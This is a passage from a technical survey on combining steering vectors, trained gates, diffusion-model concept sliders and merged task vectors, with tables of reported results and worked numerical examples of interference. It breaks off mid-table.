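Results varied by type of behaviour, which the average does not show. Six of the 14 behaviours concern style: reasoning step by step or not, humour or seriousness, and formality or informality. On the Llama and Qwen models, prompting beat joint gates in 23 of 30 comparisons of these style behaviours, including all six on Qwen-2.5-7B. For example, prompting Qwen-2.5-7B to answer without intermediate reasoning scored 90.1, compared with 70.3 for joint gates.

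Joint gates still led overall on Qwen-2.5-7B because of two behaviours that safety-trained models resist when prompted for them. Without those two, prompting would average 88.7 and joint gates 86.1. Joint gates led more broadly on Llama-3.1-8B, winning on five of the six styles, partly because prompting did badly when the target language was English. An operator who wants a formal reply in Polish may therefore gain nothing from gates if a prompt already works.

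Prompting also beat the gates when questions came in unfamiliar languages. Gurgurov and colleagues asked questions in seven languages that the gates had not seen as input, including Hindi and Greek, and steered the replies towards the original languages and styles. Prompting averaged 79, joint gates 68 and constant vectors 45, so the gates clearly transfer to new input languages.

### Knowledge under composition

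Gates do far less damage than constant vectors to a model's performance on multiple-choice tests. The table gives the average accuracy on four tests for two Llama models, which scored 70.7% without steering:

| | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients | 62.3% | 41.6% | 39.2% |
| Separate gates | 68.1% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| Joint gates | – | 63.9% | 61.2% |

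For pairs of attributes, gates trained separately preserved almost as much accuracy as gates trained together, so most of the benefit comes from using gates at all. Joint training helped more with three attributes, but only on Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was 66.5% with joint gates and 48.3% with separate ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, separate gates did slightly better for both pairs and triples. Each of these figures covers only four combinations.

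The tests compare the model's scores for the answer letters and don't require a written reply, so a gate could do well by staying nearly closed on multiple-choice questions. The tests don't measure whether the model retains as much knowledge while writing a humorous answer in Arabic.

### How the gates change during joint training

If interference comes from applying two pushes at once, one might expect jointly trained gates to take turns. The opposite happened on Llama-3.1-8B, and Gurgurov and colleagues report the same pattern on other models:

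| | Constant | Separate gates | Joint gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | – | 0.080 | 0.459 |
| Sign agreement | – | 0.713 | 0.394 |
| Interference ratio | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.793 |

Coactivation is the average of \|a₁·a₂\| over layers and generated tokens. It rises when both gates act at the same layers and tokens, or when either gate becomes stronger. If both gates grew by the same factor everywhere, the increase from 0.080 to 0.459 would mean each became 2.4 times as strong. So joint training doesn't seem to work by weakening the steering.

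Sign agreement, the share of places where the two coefficients don't have opposite signs, fell from 71% to about 39% after joint training. Where the signs were opposite, one gate was subtracting its vector and so pushing against its own attribute. It might have been correcting an excessive push from an earlier layer or offsetting a side effect of the other vector. It might also have learned to use the direction for something that has little to do with the attribute. The averages can't distinguish these explanations.

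Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the higher interference ratio as a sign that less of the combined push cancels. The ratio is the length of the combined push divided by the sum of the separate lengths:

‖a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂‖ / (\|a₁\| + \|a₂\|)

For orthogonal vectors, which can't cancel, the ratio is 0.71 when the pushes are equal. It rises to 0.79 when one push is three times as strong as the other and to 1 when only one is active. The increase from 0.765 to 0.793 could therefore come entirely from the pushes becoming more unequal. Comparing each measured length with √(a₁² + a₂²), the length expected without overlap, would separate cancellation from this effect.

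Another measurement compares the steered model with the same model when a prompt requests the attributes. Their activations' components along the steering directions differed by 8.86 on average without steering, 10.63 with constant vectors and 4.42 with joint gates. Constant vectors moved these components further from their prompted values, which is consistent with steering too strongly. The smaller difference with joint gates is harder to interpret, because training the gates on replies with the requested attributes could produce it even if they work in an unexpected way.

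### How much comes from the training examples

A trained gate differs from a constant coefficient in two ways. Its strength varies by token, and it learns from example replies. Hsu and colleagues provide evidence on which matters more, using 11 single tasks, such as translating or solving problems step by step. They trained each task's gates on ten replies. The figures are average accuracies over four models:

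| | Extracted steering vectors | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficient | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Gates trained to detect when to steer | 67.2% | – |
| Gates trained on example replies | 79.3% | 61.9% |

The gates in the middle row come from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which separates when to steer from how to steer. They adjust the strength to the context but do not learn from example replies, and here they barely improved on a constant strength. This comparison may understate their value, because every test prompt called for steering. In the original toxicity experiments, they could leave harmless text unsteered and gave a better trade-off than constant steering.

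The results for random directions are more striking. A random direction has no particular connection to translation or reasoning, yet trained gates made it nearly as effective as an extracted vector with a constant coefficient. The algebra helps to explain how. The intervention can be rewritten as

h' = (I + d·wᵀ)·h + b·d

which amounts to a small change to the model's weights. A gate is therefore close to fine-tuning, except that the output direction d stays fixed. Standard fine-tuning with equally small adapters (LoRA) averaged 75.5% on ten of the tasks, compared with 79.1% for trained gates and 66.6% for constants. Most of the gain over constants is thus available from fine-tuning on the same examples, although choosing a good direction adds something.

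The same question applies to combinations. Gurgurov and colleagues train their joint gates on example replies, which constant vectors and ORBIT do not use in this way. They say that these replies show all the attributes in a combination, but also that joint training reuses the replies generated for the behaviour alone. It is unclear how those replies were produced in each target language, so it is also unclear how much of the training used true combinations.

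The success of joint training also depends on training the gates individually first. Starting from random gates instead lowered the average score from 83.2 to 72.1 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.1 to 67.8 on Llama-3.2-3B. On the larger model, this was slightly below the 73.3 for separate gates. Extra training time probably doesn't explain the difference, since training the single gates for longer did not improve them.

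The evaluation may also favour the trained gates. Qwen3-30B wrote most of the training examples, a judge kept only those that showed the intended attribute, and Qwen3-8B scored most of the final replies. Larger judges agreed with Qwen3-8B on about 92% of items, but they were Qwen3 models too. The gates still scored worse than constants for informality alone, averaging 15.4 against 48.1, perhaps because the training examples were not informal enough.

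Two additions to the nine-model comparison would help identify the source of the gain. One is an ordinary adapter trained on the same replies, which would show whether the steering directions are needed. The other is a set of jointly trained constants, with w fixed at zero and a separate b for each vector and layer. If these constants also scored about 82, adjusting the strength token by token would be unnecessary, and an operator could tune the constants together instead.

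Joint gates also need training for each combination, because a gate that has adapted to a German vector may not suit a Polish one. Training a pair took about four and a half minutes on one GPU, after the single gates were ready. At that rate, covering all 1,013 combinations of ten attributes would take about 77 hours per model, or somewhat longer if larger combinations train more slowly. That is feasible, but the operator can no longer combine ready-made components without further training.

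## Combining sliders and semantic directions in image diffusion models

Image generators raise the same problem as language models, because someone with one control for a face's age and another for glasses will want to use both. The results are easier to check in images than in text, where changing one word can change every word after it. An operator can generate a picture with and without an edit from the same random starting point, then compare the two attribute by attribute.

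A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to its training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, for up to about 1,000 steps. An edit can change the prediction, the network's activations or its weights, and researchers have combined edits of each type by adding them together.

### Adding noise predictions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, combine predictions for separate prompts. If ε(x) is the predicted noise in image x without a prompt and ε(x|c) is the prediction for concept c, two concepts give

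ε̂ = ε(x) + w₁·[ε(x|c₁) − ε(x)] + w₂·[ε(x|c₂) − ε(x)]

Each bracket is like a steering vector that the model recomputes for every image at every step, and each w is its coefficient.

Unlike a sum of steering vectors, this sum has a statistical meaning. Predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, with the sign reversed. Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding predictions corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If the two concepts are independent of each other once the image is known, then

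p(x|c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x) · [p(x|c₁)/p(x)] · [p(x|c₂)/p(x)]

Taking the logarithm of the product and then the gradient gives the formula above with both weights at 1. The product favours images that fit each caption separately. When Liu and colleagues combined "a dog" with "the sky", they got a cloud shaped like a dog, whereas the single prompt "a dog and the sky" produced a dog under the sky.

Summing the predictions matches multiplying the distributions exactly only when no noise is left. At an intermediate step, the model needs the gradient for the product distribution after noise has blurred it, but summing the predictions gives the gradient for a product of distributions that were each blurred first. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two orders give different results.

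Suppose an image were a single number, and each of two concepts were represented by a normal distribution with variance 1. Multiplying the distributions gives a variance of ½, and adding noise of variance 1 raises that to 1.5. Summing the predictions is equivalent to adding the noise first, which widens each distribution to variance 2, and then multiplying, which gives a variance of 1. The pull towards the mean is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, so the summed predictions pull 1.5 times too hard. The formula of Liu and colleagues also subtracts a prediction made without a prompt, which reduces the error. If the unprompted distribution has variance 4, the pull is still 1.26 times too strong.

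Du and colleagues attribute failed combinations to the sampling procedure rather than the trained model. Their simplest remedy repeats the denoising step several times at each noise level, so that the image approaches a sample from the product of the blurred distributions before the noise level drops. The product at the last noise level is the correct one, but the repeated steps take more computation.

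*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that plain summing is exact if each concept controls its own set of coordinates, independently of the rest. Noise enters each coordinate separately, so the order of blurring and multiplying no longer matters. Two concepts could meet this condition if one affected only the left half of an image and the other only the right half. Age and glasses do not meet it in pixels, because they change the same face. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) adds that a trained network's output is not guaranteed to be an exact gradient.

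Liu and colleagues measured how often an image showed everything requested. The table compares their results with the rates one would expect if each concept succeeded independently, as often as it did alone:

| Task | One concept | Two: measured | Two: if independent | Three: measured | Three: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, glasses and gender | 99.3% | 92.7% | 98.5% | 68.9% | 97.8% |
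| Positions of objects | 86.4% | 59.2% | 74.7% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| Relations between objects | 60.4% | 21.8% | 36.5% | 2.8% | 22.0% |

Every combination succeeded less often than it would have if the concepts succeeded or failed independently, and in all three tasks the gap was larger with three concepts than with two. The classifiers that checked the faces were 95% to 99% accurate on real photographs, so their errors probably explain only part of the gap. Composition still did much better than a single diffusion model, GLIDE, trained on the same faces and given all the attributes at once. GLIDE succeeded in 48.7% of cases with two attributes and 27.2% with three.

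### Adding directions at the bottleneck

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that compresses the image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) adds a direction to the activations at the bottleneck, the narrowest point of the network. This is the closest counterpart in image models to adding a vector to a language model's residual stream.

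Kwon and colleagues first had to keep their edits from canceling out within each denoising step. The model uses its noise prediction twice in a step, once to estimate the finished image and once to work out how much noise to put back for the next step. Shifting the prediction changes both parts by nearly equal and opposite amounts. By their formula, when noise makes up half of the image's variance and a single step's noise makes up 0.1%, the shift has weights of −0.7075 and +0.7068 in the two parts. They therefore use the edited prediction only to estimate the finished image. When both parts change, the remaining −0.0007 could still add up over hundreds of steps, which may be why summed predictions work.

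A given bottleneck direction had the same effect on different faces. A larger coefficient strengthened the effect, and a negative one reversed it. Adding the directions for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced faces that combined these attributes. Kwon and colleagues show the combinations only in pictures, so it is unclear how much of each attribute remained.

They did, however, run a control that most studies of combined steering vectors lack. A random direction as long as the one for smiling changed the faces only slightly and left them realistic. At three times that length, random directions changed the faces in various ways but still kept them realistic. A comparable random change to the noise prediction severely distorted the image. The bottleneck therefore seems to tolerate large changes, which should help when several directions are active.

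### Age and glasses

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues also looked for meaningful directions at the bottleneck in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). A mean-difference direction could mix two attributes. For example, older people wear glasses more often, so the average difference between faces with and without glasses is partly a difference in age. The remedy is to subtract from one direction its projection onto the other, as in Gram–Schmidt.

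In a two-dimensional example, let the age direction be (1, 0) and the glasses direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding the glasses direction moves the activation 0.6 units towards old age. The projected glasses direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6·(1, 0) = (0, 0.8), and adding it doesn't change the activation's age component.

Projection removes only the overlap between the two directions. If the later layers tend to draw glasses on any older face, an age direction could still add glasses after projection. Similarly, Bhandari and colleagues' personality vectors kept most of their side effects after orthogonalisation.

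### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, moved the edit into the weights. An age slider starts from a difference between predictions, much as in composed diffusion, and uses it as a training target:

target = ε(x|person) + η·[ε(x|old person) − ε(x|young person)]

The number η sets how far the target moves towards old age. The original model computes the target, and training adjusts a small adapter until the adapted model's prediction from the prompt "person" alone matches the target. After training, generating an image no longer requires separate predictions for "old" and "young".

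The adapter is low-rank, meaning that it changes a weight matrix W₀ only by the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α·B·A

The user sets α when generating an image. Larger values strengthen the edit, and negative values make the person younger. To combine sliders, the user adds their weight changes, each scaled by its own α.

One pair of prompts can pick up unwanted attributes, just as one pair of examples can contaminate a steering vector. To keep an edit from changing race, for instance, training replaces the single difference between prompts with a sum of differences over several races. Both prompts in each difference name the same race, so what they share largely cancels. Gandikota and colleagues tested the age slider on 2,500 images. They measured age change as the increase in how well the image fits the description of the edit, as scored by CLIP, a model that matches images with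 text.

| Method | Share of images with changed race or gender | Age change |
|---|---|---|
| Full slider | 0.10 | 3.93 |
| Slider without the protective terms | 0.36 | 3.39 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 0.19 | 3.18 |
| Composed noise predictions | 0.38 | 3.14 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt (editing the prompt and adjusting attention) | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The full slider aged people the most and leaked the least, so weak steering doesn't explain its low leakage. The protective terms made the largest difference. But the test counted changes in race and gender, which are the kind of attributes the training protected. A slider might still alter hair, clothing or other attributes that its developer didn't list.

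Gandikota and colleagues say that more than 50 sliders can be combined without degrading the image. They show sequences of pictures with up to 50 sliders but don't measure whether all 50 attributes are present. An attractive final picture shows that the total change in the model's weights didn't ruin the image, but the first slider could still have lost its intended effect when the other 49 were added.

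*VIBE* (2026) used Concept Sliders to generate training examples for an image editor, but still had to filter the results for leakage. It required gender to stay the same for every slider, and limited the change in estimated age to three years for sliders that were not about age.

### What replaced them

Training a slider for each attribute takes work, and someone has to name the attribute first. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the main ways a model's images for one prompt vary and makes each one a slider. The paper demonstrates this on FLUX Schnell, a transformer model, with prompts including "toy". Users can combine the sliders but are limited to the variations the method finds. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a single sparse autoencoder to control many attributes, including some it wasn't trained on.

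In *CompSlider*, Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025) address interference more directly. They argue that adjusting sliders one after another ignores the entanglement between attributes, so they set all the values together. This is the image counterpart of training gates jointly.

Much recent work also edits existing pictures from written instructions. *SliderEdit* (2025) gives each instruction in a prompt its own strength, using adapters that learn to suppress individual instructions. Many newer models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move from noise towards an image, and slider methods now work with these models too. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) finds an adapter direction in the velocity whose sign switches the lights in a scene on or off. *FreeSliders* (2025) and *FlowSlider* (2026) need no training. Keeping controls independent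 remains a problem in this newer work, and *SliderEdit++* (October 2026) lists it among the limitations of existing sliders that it tries to reduce.

### Measuring each attribute

*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) provides the most useful numbers on combinations. It defines each control by a formula applied to the pixels. For example, warmth is the average red value minus the average blue value, and contrast is the standard deviation of brightness. This avoids using a judge model, with its halo effects and changing standards.

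Each adapter is trained to change its own measurement by a set amount and leave the others unchanged. Removing the second requirement roughly doubled the largest side effect. Each measurement is divided by the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles in ordinary generated images, so that changes in warmth and contrast are comparable.

As with steering vectors, the raw coefficients were an unreliable measure of strength. With the same coefficient, the strongest slider had 63.2 times the effect of the weakest. Calibration on four other picture subjects reduced this ratio to 2.2.

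Chen and colleagues define selectivity as the change in the intended attribute divided by the largest change in any other. A value below 1 means that a side effect was larger than the intended effect. These are the results for single controls on Stable Diffusion XL, a U-Net model:

| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Warmth | Contrast | Tint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.47 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
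| FreeSliders | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| Measured Sliders | 4.62 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 2.59 |

The comparison favours Measured Sliders, because training used nearly the same measurements as the test. Concept Sliders learn from words, and "brighter" may reasonably suggest a sunnier scene with warmer colours. Even with this advantage, the saturation slider from Measured Sliders changed another attribute slightly more than it changed saturation.

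The researchers then switched on two or three of the five sliders together, with every combination of increases and decreases, without training on any combination:

| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes moved in the requested direction | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| Smallest requested change, in natural ranges | 0.356 | 0.240 |
| Additivity error | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Largest change in an attribute that should stay still | 0.349 | 0.406 |
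| Passed the strict test | 45.2% | 15.1% |

The strict test requires correct directions, a change of at least 0.2 natural ranges in each requested attribute, an error of no more than 0.25, a side effect of no more than 0.5, and an image that still resembles the original. Most pairs moved in the right directions but failed on size, side effects or resemblance, so reporting only directions would make composition look almost solved.

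The additivity error measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. If it is also expressed in natural ranges, it equals about 18% of the smallest requested change for pairs and 48% for triples. Additivity therefore seems a fair approximation for two sliders and a poor one for the weakest of three. Attributes also moved in the right direction less often in triples than the pair results suggest. If each attribute moved correctly 98.3% of the time, independently of the others, pairs would succeed 96.7% of the time and triples 95.1%, but the measured rate for triples was 86.1%.

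Some of this interference may come from the attributes themselves. Pixels have a maximum value, so making a bright picture brighter can flatten its highlights and lower its contrast whatever the method. These attributes are also simple properties of colour and light, whereas measuring age or facial expression would still need a classifier, which may have learned the same associations as the image model.

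It is also uncertain whether the results for combinations carry over to transformers, because the five sliders in the combination test belonged to the U-Net model. Chen and colleagues tested single controls on one transformer, FLUX.1-dev. There, a lighting slider trained on text changed the lighting steadily in only 9.6% of cases, compared with 99.8% with their measured target and 98.2% with FreeSliders, which needs no training.

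### Editing at different denoising steps

A diffusion model runs its whole network at every denoising step, whereas a language model's layers run once for each token. A user can therefore choose at which steps an edit acts, as well as where in the network. Early steps settle the broad content of an image, and late steps add fine detail.

Kwon and colleagues edit only in the early steps, then let the model continue normally, and add a little fresh noise near the end to improve quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (October 2026) still describes bottleneck editing in these three stages. Larger changes need a longer editing stage, so turning a photograph into a Pixar character takes more edited steps than adding a smile.

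Gandikota and colleagues do almost the reverse, leaving their sliders off at the start. Switching the slider on between steps 850 and 750, counting down from 1,000, gave the best balance. Earlier activation made the edit stronger but changed more of the image. The two findings are compatible because Kwon and colleagues protect the layout in other ways. Part of each update still follows the unedited prediction, and training penalises changes to the rest of the image.

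The denoising step at which edits are made could also affect how well they add up. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspace in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that over a certain range of noise levels, the model's estimate of the finished image responds almost linearly to small changes in the noisy one. Within a single step in that range, the combined effect of two small edits should be close to the sum of their separate effects, though errors could build up over many steps.

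Two attributes could also be edited at separate stages, such as age early and colour late. The edits would never act at the same step, but the colour edit would still start from a face that the age edit had changed, much as a steering vector at a later layer acts on activations that an earlier one has changed. Zhou and colleagues' finding that topic forms before sentiment in a diffusion language model suggests that the same schedule might work for text. The image version would be easy to test, because a formula can measure the colour change with and without the age edit. If the age edit shrank the colour change less when the stages were separate than when both edits were active throughout, separating them would have reduced the interference.

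## Adding weight changes: task arithmetic and model merging

Concept Sliders combine by adding their weight changes, and fine-tuned language models can be combined the same way. Someone with one model trained to write code and another trained to give safe answers can add both sets of changes to their common starting model to get a single model. This is called model merging. Researchers have developed several remedies for the conflicts it causes, some of which might also help with steering vectors.

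### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from:

τ = θ_tuned − θ₀

The edited model has weights θ₀ + λ·τ, where θ₀ is the original weights and the task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights away from it. In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on toxic comments, and the resulting task vector was subtracted from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure.

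They also added task vectors for eight image classification tasks, including satellite photographs and traffic signs. Models that combined two tasks kept 98.9% of the separately trained models' accuracy on average, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were mostly close to orthogonal, with the largest overlaps between digit recognition tasks.

### A steering vector is a change to a bias

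A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*, adding a steering vector to the output is the same as changing the bias:

(W·x + b) + a·v = W·x + (b + a·v)

The last linear step in each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so adding a·v to its bias adds a·v to the stream. Two steering vectors at one layer change the bias from b to b + a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂, and vectors at different layers change different biases. Combining steering vectors is therefore task arithmetic in which each task vector is zero except in one bias. The equivalence is exact if the coefficients are constant and the vectors are added at every token, including prompt tokens. Many current models have no biases, but one can add a bias that starts at zero.

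*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains steering vectors in this form, as one constant after each layer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias inside a layer receives different gradients than a vector in the residual stream, so the two can learn different things.

Changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔW·x to its output, which varies with the input x. Weight changes can interact even in a network with no nonlinear steps. Suppose a network computes y = w₂·w₁·x and both weights start at 1. Raising either weight to 2 increases the output from x to 2x. Adding the two increases would give 3x, but raising both weights gives 4x. Steering vectors add constants instead. In the same network, this gives y = w₂·(w₁·x + b₁) + b₂, where the effects of b₁ and b₂ always add up, so steering vectors avoid this source of interaction.

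Steering can come closer to fine-tuning if the shift depends on the activation. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained such shifts after each layer and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trainable parameters. These shifts are more like trained gates than constant vectors.

Weight changes, like steering vectors, can also be too strong. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as the strength grew, the log-odds of the desired behaviour rose steadily and then levelled off, whether the intervention was a vector, an adapter or a direct weight change. Valid, coherent answers also became less likely. A merged model can therefore fail because the total change is too large, just as a sum of steering vectors can.

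### Opposite signs and small changes

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways task vectors conflict. Fine-tuning on one task may raise a weight while fine-tuning on another lowers it, so averaging leaves little of either change. Small, unimportant changes can also dilute a large one. If one model raises a weight by 0.6 and two others barely change it, the average rise is only about 0.2. Across 11 tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of each model's changes did not harm its performance.

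Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim:** keep the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. **Choose a sign:** add the remaining changes to each weight and keep the sign of the total.
3. **Average:** for each weight, average only the nonzero changes with that sign.

Here is an invented example with four weights, where trimming keeps half the entries:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
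|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Task B | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | −0.025 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chosen sign | + | none | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

TIES preserves the large changes that averaging would shrink. But it raises weight 1 by 0.8, although task B needed that weight to fall.

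With full fine-tuning and tuned settings, TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points on two language models and two image models. The merged models still scored 8 to 17 points below separately trained ones.

### Overlapping subspaces

Weight changes can also conflict through the directions they read from and write to. *Model Merging* (2026) finds these directions by singular value decomposition and treats overlap between tasks as interference. Making different tasks' directions orthogonal improved the merged image classifiers, much as orthogonalisation prevents steering vectors from cancelling.

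How well these methods work depends on which models are merged. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined randomly chosen fine-tuned models and found that plain task arithmetic worked better than subspace-based methods. This is probably because subspace-based methods rely on each model having specialised in a distinct task.

Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure interference between weights. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the variance of the changes at each weight, so two identical task vectors have zero interference. That makes sense for averaging, but adding the vectors doubles the change and could alter the model too much.

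### Random dropping and rescaling

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), drops changes at random rather than dropping the small ones. If it keeps each change with probability p, it divides the kept changes by p. Keeping half of task A's changes might leave the first and fourth, which double to 1.6 and 0.1. The average over many random draws is the original task vector. After dropping 90% of the changes, the activations at every layer had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the fine-tuned model.

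*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) explains when DARE fails. The expected damage is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of changes kept, and to the squared size of the changes, weighted by how sensitive the model is to each one. The value of (1 − p)/p is 1 when half the changes remain, 9 when a tenth remain and 99 when a hundredth remain. The formula predicted the damage to six released models until the predicted damage was about as large as the effect of fine-tuning itself. Beyond that point, DARE no longer preserved the fine-tuned model. Some ordinary fine-tuned models reach that point when DARE drops 90% of their changes.

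It is less clear why random dropping should reduce interference. If DARE drops changes independently from two task vectors, their average dot product stays the same, so each moves the weights just as far along the other. But their lengths grow by a factor of about 1/√p, where p is the fraction of changes kept, and this multiplies their cosine by p. With a tenth of the changes left, a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.03. The cosine falls because each vector now contains random noise, so the lower value alone is not evidence of less interference.

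### When each task has its own inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the main theoretical account of why task vectors can be added. They call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks,

- f(x; θ₀ + a₁·τ₁ + a₂·τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + a₁·τ₁) for inputs x from task 1
- f(x; θ₀ + a₁·τ₁ + a₂·τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + a₂·τ₂) for inputs x from task 2

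and the output on all other inputs stays as it was.

One way to encourage this is to fine-tune a linearised copy of the model, which replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the starting weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·g(x)

Here g(x) contains the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The effects of different task vectors on the output now add exactly. With eight task vectors combined, linearised fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 76.5% on the smallest of three image models, from 75.5% to 81.3% on the next, and from 85.1% to 88.5% on the largest.

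Linearity doesn't explain why ordinary task arithmetic works, though. Accuracy with ordinary task vectors fell from 71.4% in the smallest model to 57.1% in a linearised copy of it, so the original accuracy depended partly on the model's nonlinear parts.

Linearity also does not guarantee disentanglement. Suppose τ₁ = (2, 0), and an input from task 2 has slopes g(x) = (0.5, 1). The first task vector then changes the output on that input by 2×0.5 = 1. This is a cross-effect but not interference, because the effects of the two task vectors still add perfectly. Preventing it requires τ₁·g(x) to be zero on task 2's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that pre-training produces some of this separation, which randomly initialised networks lack.

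The definition of disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to both tasks. That is reasonable for satellite photographs and traffic signs, since a merged classifier needs only one skill for each image. But an operator who wants warm replies in German needs both attributes in every reply, and disentanglement would require each reply to be the same as with one vector alone. The success of merged classifiers is therefore weak evidence that steered attributes will combine.

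### Two task vectors on the same prompt

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, ran a test much closer to the steering problem. They varied the coefficients of two task vectors over a grid, with 36 settings where both were active, and tested both on the same prompts. Adding the separate changes in the model's scores for the next token gave a prediction for the merged model. They then divided the error in this prediction by the merged model's total change from the starting model, using a measure of distance between probability distributions. These are the averages for code prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with all task vectors scaled to the same length:

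| Added to a code task vector | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% |
| Safety | 8.5% |
| Code, from another training run | 9.3% |

Task vectors for related tasks added up least well. Adding the vectors from two training runs on the same task also pushes the model twice as far in a similar direction, so part of their 9.3% may come from pushing too far. The random control is weak because a random weight change barely alters what a model does. A better control would change the output as much as a real task vector does.

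The prompt affected the departure as much as the pair did. On code prompts, the departure was 6.0 points larger with safety than with mathematics, but on mathematics prompts the difference was only 0.1. On a public set of code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. Putting those prompts in the instruction format used for fine-tuning reduced the difference to 0.3, while an unfamiliar chat format raised it to 12.5. Testing a merged model only in its training format could therefore hide most of the interaction.

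Summaries of the weights did not predict the results for new tasks, although Zhu and colleagues' rough forecasts from earlier pairs got the direction right in all eight comparisons. In Ong and colleagues' study, cosines between steering vectors also predicted side effects poorly. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes interactions between merging conflicts as often non-additive and hard to analyse. Zhu and colleagues mainly measured the first token of the answer, so their percentages may not hold for complete replies.

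### Five personality traits in one model

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, used task vectors for attributes that do have to share an answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues showing a high or low level of each Big Five trait, which gave ten task vectors. They then merged five at a time, one for each trait, and had a GPT model score the merged model's answers to a personality questionnaire. Control is the correlation between a trait's coefficient and its score:

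| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One task vector | above 0.9 |
| Five, added | 0.58 |
| Five, with TIES | 0.58 |
| Five, with DARE | 0.65 |
| Five, with TIES and DARE | 0.62 |
| Prompting for five traits | 0.83 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker control to overlap between the task vectors, which had cosine similarities above 0.3. But they tested single vectors at coefficients up to 2.0 and combinations only up to 0.4, because the model followed instructions less well with stronger combinations. A narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference. With the same noise, cutting the range to a fifth would reduce a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.4. Testing single vectors up to 0.4 would show how much of the drop comes from combining them.

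DARE gave better control than plain addition, but not as good as prompting. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to less overlap, but dropping half the changes leaves the average dot product unchanged, so the reason remains unclear.

Their subtraction results suggest another problem. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait, as expected. Subtracting a low-trait vector also lowered it for all five traits in their table, although they report that it raised them. The openness score, for example, fell from 4.24 to 3.44. The task vectors probably share a component for conversational, human-like answers, and removing it made the model more likely to say it has no feelings. Subtracting the low-trait vector from the high-trait one should cancel much of this shared component, as paired examples do for a mean-difference vector.

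### Merging against steering

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared merging and steering on three styles that can appear together: heavy analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They trained an adapter for each style on three small models and tested every combination. A classifier checked whether each requested style appeared:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
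| Adapters, added | 78.2% |
| Adapters, with DARE | 78.5% |
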